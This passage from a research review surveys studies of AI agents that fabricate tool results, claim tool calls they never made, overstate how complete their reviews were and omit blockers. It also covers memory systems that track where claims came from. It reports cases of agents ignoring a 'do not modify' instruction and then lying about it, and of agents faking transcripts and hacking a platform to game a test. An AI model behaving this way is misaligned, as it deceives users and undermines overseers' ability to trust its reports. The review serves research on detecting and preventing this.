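Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what an agent reports when it does call a tool but gets no answer. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems for things such as banking, flights and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The software forced the model to call the tool, then returned a result that did not contain the answer, however often the model retried.

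Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the replies into four groups. In an honest report, the agent says that the retrieval failed. In an unfaithful refusal, it blames an invented policy or limitation. In a hedged reply, it gives a value with a warning, and in a fabrication, it gives a value without one. The "dishonest rate" combines fabrications and unfaithful refusals. The main analysis used 688 questions, after excluding those that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, because a refusal to answer them could be truthful.

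The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a neutral prompt, 10.17% of its replies were dishonest, and 8.43% were fabrications. These figures rose to 14.10% and 13.95% with a prompt like those in deployed products, which included an instruction to base the answer on the tool's value. With a stronger version of that instruction, the dishonest rate was 12.06%, so it did not rise steadily as the instruction got stronger. The table shows the dishonest rate for each kind of failure.

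| What the tool returned | Status given by the tool | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | OK | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled text, such as "#Zx!!" | OK | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | OK | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | OK | 8.1% | 3.5% |
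| A server error | Error | 1.2% | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0% |

The model almost always reported a failure honestly when the tool's output stated it. When the tool failed but gave its status as OK, the model had to work out that the result was not evidence for any answer, and its rate of dishonest reports under the deployment prompt averaged 18.8%.

These rates count both repeated garbled text, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", and invented values, such as a balance of $4,182.30, as fabrications. A user can see that something is wrong with the first but not with the second. The published figures do not separate the two, and the two highest rates occur where the tool returned a placeholder or garbled text that the model could repeat.

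Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none told the model what to do when a tool failed. They then tested three additions or changes to their own deployment prompt:

| Deployment prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.10% |
| With an added instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
| With the instruction to verify replacing the one to rely on the tool | 4.51% |
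| With an added check and a required line stating whether retrieval succeeded | 0.87% |

In the last version, the model had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Compared with the unchanged prompt, 92 replies improved and one got worse. Requiring this line helped less in the prompts of existing frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, it lowered the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the systems held out for testing.

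More than 99% of the replies in which a model wrote "FAILED" were honest reports. However, every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would also have scored perfectly. Testing whether the label distinguishes failure from success would require including tools that worked.

The prompt effects also appeared in three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI. Their fabrication rates were 6 to 17 percentage points higher with the deployment prompt than with the neutral prompt. All four models are much older than the frontier models of late 2026, so the pattern across failure types is more informative than the exact rates.

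### Results from calls that never ran

An agent can also report a tool's result without having called the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) looked for such reports from 13 older models with access to simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A rule-based classifier flagged a run if the agent got no tool output but its answer claimed a result or action that required a tool.

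The classifier flagged no runs by GPT-4o, 38.5% by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% by Hermes 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Gurram compared the flags with a language model's verdicts on 734 runs without a tool call. About 96% of the flags agreed with the verdicts, but the classifier missed about a third of the cases that the language model identified, so the percentages of flagged runs are probably too low.

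Much of the problem came from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A proprietary model made no successful tool request in 469 runs. In 462 of these, it had written a request and a final answer in the same piece of text, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. The model had predicted the tool's output and then treated its prediction as the real output, the error that Ortega and colleagues described. With an interface designed for tool calls, Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%, so the fabrication rates depend on the harness as well as the model.

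In a pilot, Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated tool use in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only GPT-4.1 fabricated noticeably less with real tools. The pilot suggests that simulation was not the main cause of fabrication, at least in these models.

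Human graders can easily miss this behaviour. Three annotators judged 100 runs using short descriptions of each task, without the correct tool results. They agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from that of Gurram's log-based program in 18 of the 85 runs the program could check. The tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result.

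### Unfinished work and unreported obstacles

Newer agents usually call their tools, but they often overstate how much they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of proofs, and to explain the scope of the review. The files all fit within each model's context. The researchers counted a file as "touched" if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

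A language model then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had touched. When the review was incomplete, the agent claimed to have completed it in 52.8% of reports, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 for four of the models.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
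|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The ranking depends on whether omissions count as misreporting. Grok-4.6 made few false claims of completeness, but in most of its runs it didn't mention that it had skipped files.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. But agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, so the worst reviews were not the ones with false claims. False claims are harmful because the user isn't warned that the review was incomplete.

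In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents covered more files when they were required to delegate work to subagents. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, 83–100% still misled the user, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. The main agent's report then presents those claims as if someone had verified them.

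The exact rates can't be assumed to hold for agents' work in general. The benchmark has only five scenarios, which the researchers developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They chose demanding material partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a related problem in two newer models. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

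Developers now test for such behaviour themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion.

### Incident counts and sampled reports

Researchers can study what happens outside experiments by collecting user complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issues posted on the GitHub pages of coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They labelled 86 of these as deception (an unsupported claim to have done something), 53 as fabrication (forged evidence, such as a fake log) and 50 as false assurance. The labels describe output, not intent, and one incident can have several. In one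 case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a configuration file after a developer had told it not to modify existing code. It then claimed to have undone the change and reported that a comparison of the files showed no differences, although the differences were still there.

Such counts do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from or how many failures went unreported. The 86 reports would mean 860 false claims if people reported one in ten, or 86,000 if they reported one in a thousand. The share of incidents that involve deception, about 16%, is also unreliable as an estimate, since a deleted database is hard to overlook while a convincing false report may go unnoticed.

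Estimating how often agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims requires a sample that includes sessions in which nobody complained. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the preceding records and found that 162, or 37.24%, contained at least one such claim.

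In these failures, agents may more often overstate what their work achieved than report tests they never ran. For a separate analysis, the researchers collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken, and 21 misstated the result of a check or lookup. In 235 cases, or 69.3%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and tests. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

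These 339 claims over-represent mistakes that users can notice, so the proportions may differ among all false claims. Still, the examples show that the log has to show both that a test ran and that the test bears on the claim. The plugin's test supported the claim that the plugin started with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent only inferred that it would start with the real one.

### Working tools with misleading output

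A log is also text about the world, and it can mislead even if it records every tool's output accurately. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. When asked for documents from 1920, the assistant's search tool fetched at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772. Another tool searched no more than the first million characters of a text but printed "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing.

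Jeffries built 40 cases around four such defects and wrote two versions of each tool's output, one misleading and one complete. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered questions from the output in 1,200 total runs. The table shows how often the models made a false or unsupported claim in the 32 main cases.

| What the misleading output left out | Misleading output | Complete output |
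|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The complete versions sometimes also included instructions for handling the missing information, so the improvement may not come from disclosure alone. The last row shows a different failure. The user wanted the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number, and the models presented it as the page number even when it was labeled as a document number.

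Models that checked the answers were misled too. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool's output supported it. For the first three defects, they accepted the false answer all 90 times when shown the misleading output and rejected it all 90 times when shown the complete output.

In a further test, the checkers judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written. They accepted about as many when asked whether the answer was supported (96%) as when asked whether it was correct (98%). Adding the missing facts lowered acceptance to 61% when the question was about support and to zero when it was about correctness.

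Careful wording would have avoided some of these errors without any change to the tools. "Found 20 document(s)" supports the claim that the search returned 20 documents, and Jeffries accepted answers worded that way. The claim that the archive contains 20 is an inference. An agent that distinguished the two could report the search result and add that it did not know the total. Careful wording would have been less likely to prevent errors based on "Searched the FULL text", because that statement was false for the longest documents.

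### Training labels from logs

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims success to one that admits a gap. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the benchmark. Nobody knows how the models would have behaved without the training, so this result doesn't show whether it helped.

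With logs, developers could label claims of verification directly. They would split a report into separate claims, find the matching tool calls and compare the results:

| Log | Report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran and all passed | "All tests passed" | Supported |
| The tests ran and one failed | "All tests passed" | Contradicted |
| No tests ran | "All tests passed" | Contradicted |
| No tests ran | "I did not run the tests" | Supported |
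| No tests ran | Nothing about tests | Omission |

These labels could also supply the correct answers for a scoring rule on evidential status. Simple programs can check reported commands and results against the log, but a claim like "the bug is fixed" needs a reader to judge it. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common failures. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its flags were correct. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

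Developers may not need to check every report. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for "all tests passed" and $h$ points for an honest statement that the agent did not run them. If a log check catches a share $a$ of false claims and replaces the point with a penalty of $k$, a false claim earns on average

$$(1-a) - ak = 1 - a(1+k).$$

Honesty then pays better than the false claim if

$$a > \frac{1-h}{1+k}.$$

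With $h = 0.3$ and $k = 1$, catching just over 35% of false claims is enough. If honest admissions earn no reward, the required share rises to 50%.

A model could still game this reward, most easily by not mentioning tests, since it then makes no false claims about them. Penalising only the claims that the log contradicts would favour the omissions that were common in Grok-4.6's reports. Developers could prevent this by requiring every report to state which of the requested checks the agent ran, and by penalising omissions too.

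An agent could also run a check that cannot fail, such as taking a reading from the furnace software in demonstration mode, and truthfully report that it passed. The log would support the report. Developers could catch this by running the same check on a copy of the program with a known bug in the behaviour being checked. If the check still passes, it should not count as verification of that behaviour.

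Models can also learn to fool graders that read the log. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict tool outputs learned to insert assurances of success. A judge gave these predictions higher scores although they were no more accurate. If the reward also depends on the agent's private reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning, so Xiao and colleagues advise against training directly on the reasoning that testers use to detect honesty bugs.

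Agents may tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident, investigated by the evaluation organisation METR, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Training labels must therefore come from a log that the agent cannot alter.

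## Memory systems that store the origin of each claim

An execution log covers one session. Agents that work with the same user for months also need a memory, so software summarises each conversation, stores the summary and retrieves it later. Developers can have this software record the evidence for each claim instead of training the model to remember it.

Ordinary memory software often loses the origin of a claim when it summarises. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that Alice had become an administrator. In ten constructed cases, both products always stored a confident statement such as "Alice's clearance is admin", while a control that stored the conversation word for word never did. When an agent used mem0's record to decide on access requests, all five models in the study wrongly granted 72% of them. Tagging the record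 "unverified" lowered this only to 28–52%.

This can happen without an attacker. In other sessions, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the memory never received. Both products kept the old claim as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted about 70% of requests.

Kwon also put the false claim directly into the prompt in different wordings. Most models acted on a flat assertion whether it had no source, was attributed to "a user" or cited a forged system of record. Adding "probably" cut wrong grants from 81% to between 0% and 40%, but "reportedly" made little difference to most models.

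Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven language models. In each of 350 pairs of conversations, the same claim came once from the user and once from a source that the user had not endorsed. In 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model, the model stored some unendorsed claims as if they had more authority than their source. The remaining combination stored none of the unendorsed claims. When the instructions required the models to store every claim, 55.8% of unendorsed claims gained authority in this way. Also requiring the memory to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%.

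### Roles and promotion rules

In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu record each claim's origin in the data structure instead of relying on the claim's wording to convey it. Each claim is a node in the graph they use to trace sources, and it has a period of validity, a list of who may see it, and one of nine roles.

| Group | Roles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | The furnace returned 183 °C; the user wrote that they prefer Celsius |
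| Derived | Deterministic derivation, memory interpretation, recorded belief | The average of three readings |
| Unverified | Model prior, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | A figure recalled from the weights; an unchecked web page |

To promote a claim, the system adds a new node with a new role and leaves the old one in place. An attributed report can become a memory interpretation, while a model prior can become a hypothesis marked as such. But a guess can't become an observation. Let $D$ be the nodes that a new claim depends on, $\tau(u)$ the role of node $u$, $\mathcal{U}$ the unverified roles and $\mathcal{X}$ the grounded ones. The new claim's role $r$ must satisfy

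$$(\exists u \in D : \tau(u) \in \mathcal{U}) \implies r \notin \mathcal{X}.$$

A claim can enter the graph as an observed event only if the system has checked the device, the path the data took and the time. A signed message from a user can support an attributed report but never an observed event.

The formula checks only the nodes that a claim depends on directly, so a policy could allow a hypothesis to become a recorded belief, and that belief to become an observed event, without breaking the rule at either step. He and Yu's sample promotions do not include this route, but to prevent it a developer would have to forbid one of the steps or check the claim's indirect dependencies too.

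The same graph supports He and Yu's test of independence, which treats two claims as independent only if both have accepted sources and they share none of them. If an agent stores three summaries of one web page, they count as one source at most, and as none if the policy does not accept the page. A fourth summary that combines the page with a laboratory report would still not be independent of the other three, even though it contains new evidence, so the test sometimes ignores real support.

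### Checking claims before release

A correct label in the store does not help if the model ignores it, as Kwon's models often did with the "unverified" tag. He and Yu therefore add a program that checks the agent's draft reply. It splits the draft into claims, looks up each one in the graph and marks it as supported, unknown or unavailable. It also flags evidence that conflicts, has expired or that the recipient is not allowed to see. The program then releases, qualifies or blocks each claim.

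He and Yu tested the program on 24 cases, 19 with an unsafe claim and five with a properly supported one. The unsafe claims included a simulation presented as an observation, an expired permission and several records with a single source.

| Release rule | Unsafe claims released without qualification | Supported claims released |
|---|---|---|
| Release anything stored or recalled | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
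| Check the source tag | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check the full record | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The source tag did badly because it does not show whether two records share a source or whether a claim has expired. But He and Yu wrote the cases by hand to match their own rules, so a perfect score shows mainly that the program implements those rules. The test used no language model and left out the check that decides whether something may enter the graph as an observation. It also skipped finding claims in ordinary prose, because the program received structured claims with their original sources already listed.

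### Separating facts, opinions and source text

*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes Hindsight, a memory system that has been run with language models on conversational benchmarks. Hindsight divides memory into four stores. The first holds facts about the world ("Alice works at Google"), and the second holds the agent's own experiences ("I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice"). The third holds the agent's opinions, each with a confidence score, and the fourth holds summaries of what the agent knows about each person or thing. The paper calls these summaries "observations", although they are inferred from stored facts.

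With a 20-billion-parameter model, Hindsight answered 83.6% of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a test of memory across conversations. The same model answered 39.0% correctly when it received the full history instead. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), Hindsight scored 64.1% on a version of the BEAM benchmark with 10 million tokens of history, and the next-best system scored 40.6%. Both comparisons test Hindsight as a whole, including its four kinds of search, so they do not show how much the separate stores contributed.

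The stores also separate claims by subject more than by evidence. A user's rumour that Alice works at Google would probably go in the same store as a fact the agent had checked. Zhu and Wu (2026), who built a competing system, add in *Agent Zero Memory* that Hindsight replaces a belief with its newest version and keeps no record of earlier ones. Their system labels the origin of each item and lets an answer cite only items that the model has opened. They say this rules out fabrication, but a model can still open a page and cite it for a claim the page does not support.

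Eywa, the system in Joshi (2026), *Eywa*, keeps the original conversation unchanged and treats every extracted fact as a revisable belief linked to it. Before storing a fact, a program checks four things:

- The fact's wording overlaps enough with the source.
- Exact values such as dates, percentages and web addresses match.
- The subject appears in the source or among known entities.
- Negation and uncertainty survive.

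The last check targets the failure Kwon measured. In an audit, the program rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, mostly because they overlapped too little with the source or contained invented values. This count doesn't show how many unsupported facts passed.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Eywa answered 90.2% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. It scored 88.2% on LongMemEval with GPT-4o. Joshi says that the links show what the source supports, not what is true.

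*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, MemIR, which draws explicitly on the psychology of source monitoring. MemIR stores verbatim evidence, search cues and claims as different types, and only claims linked to evidence can serve as facts. On a 400-question version of BEAM, it averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On questions the agent should decline to answer, it scored 37.5, compared with 25.0 for the best alternative, so it still answered many of them without evidence.

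### Capping trust by origin

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) found that LoCoMo hardly tests whether a memory system can weigh evidence. Singh's system, Nous, assigns a probability to each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' rule. On part of LoCoMo, accuracy did not fall when Nous instead always accepted the latest statement, because the conversations rarely contain conflicting claims of different reliability. A high LoCoMo score is therefore weak evidence that Eywa or Hindsight tracks what claims are based on.

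Nous gives each incoming claim a reliability of

$$r = \min(\text{trust in the channel}, \text{confidence of the wording}).$$

In Nous, confident wording can't raise trust in a statement above the limit for its channel. This limit matters because a model that judged reliability from wording alone gave false statements that sounded authoritative an average score of 0.96. In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against Nous, but it always succeeded against a memory that accepted the latest statement and eventually succeeded against one that counted votes.

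The result follows from the update rule. If a fact has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the reported value by $r/(1-r)$. At a trust of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.25, so every repetition makes the claim less likely. Nous therefore treats the channel as wrong more often than right, but an uninformative source should leave the odds unchanged. At a trust of 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5, and 50 repetitions raise the odds about 600 million times because the rule counts every copy as new evidence. Singh found that the defence failed above a trust of about 0.55. A graph like He and Yu's could limit that damage by tracing the copies to one source.

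The cap also blocks true corrections. When they came through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. When a trusted tool relayed the attacker's claim, the attack succeeded every time unless the claim kept the low trust of its original source. Singh simulated claims keeping their source's trust but did not build software to track it.

### Recording what a verdict depends on

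The designs above mainly track who made a claim. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, instead track what a test result depends on. Suppose an agent checks a software library and records that it passed. The library uses a model that was digitally signed with a key. Weeks later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The recorded result was correct when the agent wrote it, but the library would now fail the check, and the user's message doesn't mention the library.

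The memory system Tether adds a field to each verdict that lists the exact version of everything the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything it finds has failed or has a newer version, the program changes "passed" to "not established", and the agent has to check again. The model that writes the memory also has instructions to record a pass only when the verification tool returned one, never from its own reasoning.

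The researchers tested this in simulated conversations with 720 requests to publish three to five items each, 2,903 items in total. The table shows how often the agent published items that should have failed because of something they depended on, and how many checks it made per item.

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
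| Same memory without the dependency field | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. This is the best evidence for any of these designs, because comparing Tether with the same memory without the field that records dependencies isolates the effect of that field.

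In the main setting, however, users stated the dependencies in the same conversation as the verdict. Tether's failure rate rose to 9.4% when they stated them in an earlier session and 22.1% when they stated them in a later one, because the writing model often missed the link. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30.1% of the failing items even in the main setting. The agent should still check everything when a single unsafe publication would be unacceptable and the links may be incomplete.

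### Who assigns the first label

All these systems can preserve a mistake as reliably as a fact, so someone or something has to label each source correctly at the start. If the graph records furnace software in demonstration mode as a sensor, every claim derived from its output will be wrongly traced to a measurement.

| System | How it gets the first label |
|---|---|
| He and Yu's graph | A check of the device or channel, which the tested program did not include |
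| Hindsight | A language model chooses the store |
| Eywa | Software records the speaker and time; a language model proposes the belief |
| Nous | Singh set the trust level of each channel by hand |
| Tether | A language model lists the dependencies |

Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each stored memory, and a program then used the role of that message's sender to label the memory. In a test that went from conversation to action, the labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%.

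The sender's role is easy to store because chat software already records it. Zhan and colleagues' rule gives the highest authority to users and the lowest to tools. That ranking suits deciding whether a user wants an address changed, but it would put a user's guess about a melting point above a furnace reading. It would also give the furnace and a web search the same label, because both are tools. Since an agent may falsely report a test, a label for evidential status has to come from software that records which tool ran and whether the tool could have returned a different result.

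In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that evaluates the complete provenance chain, and few systems reported to protect their records against tampering.

A wrong label does less damage if the system records which sources each claim depends on. If someone discovers that the furnace was in demonstration mode, He and Yu's design withdraws support from every claim that relied on it, unless the claim has another complete set of valid sources. A second source can also expose the error earlier. When Kwon gave the access agent a reliable staff directory alongside the false memory, three models never granted access wrongly and still approved the legitimate requests.

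### Claims that come from the weights

A memory record starts when the agent starts running, so it can't show how the model picked up a claim during pretraining. He and Yu's graph would label any figure recalled from the weights as a model prior. This label gives the origin correctly, but it covers both the boiling point of water, which people have measured many times, and a reference that the model invented.

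He and Yu avoid much of this problem by limiting their rules to claims about the agent, its user and their relationships. Their program could block "I measured the solder at 183 °C" if the graph contains no such observation, but its rules don't cover the plain statement that the solder melts at 183 °C. A developer who extended the rules to general knowledge would have to block most of the useful things a model can say, or present them all as hypotheses.

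A memory system can also record a model's parametric knowledge as coming from another source. If a model corrects a figure while summarising a page, the system would attribute the corrected figure to the page. Eywa's comparison of exact values would catch a changed date or percentage, but it might miss a changed explanation that uses similar words.

An agent can check a figure it recalled from the model's weights, such as a melting point, by looking it up in a laboratory report or melting a sample. The memory then gains a new node with its own source, and later claims can depend on that node instead of on the weights.
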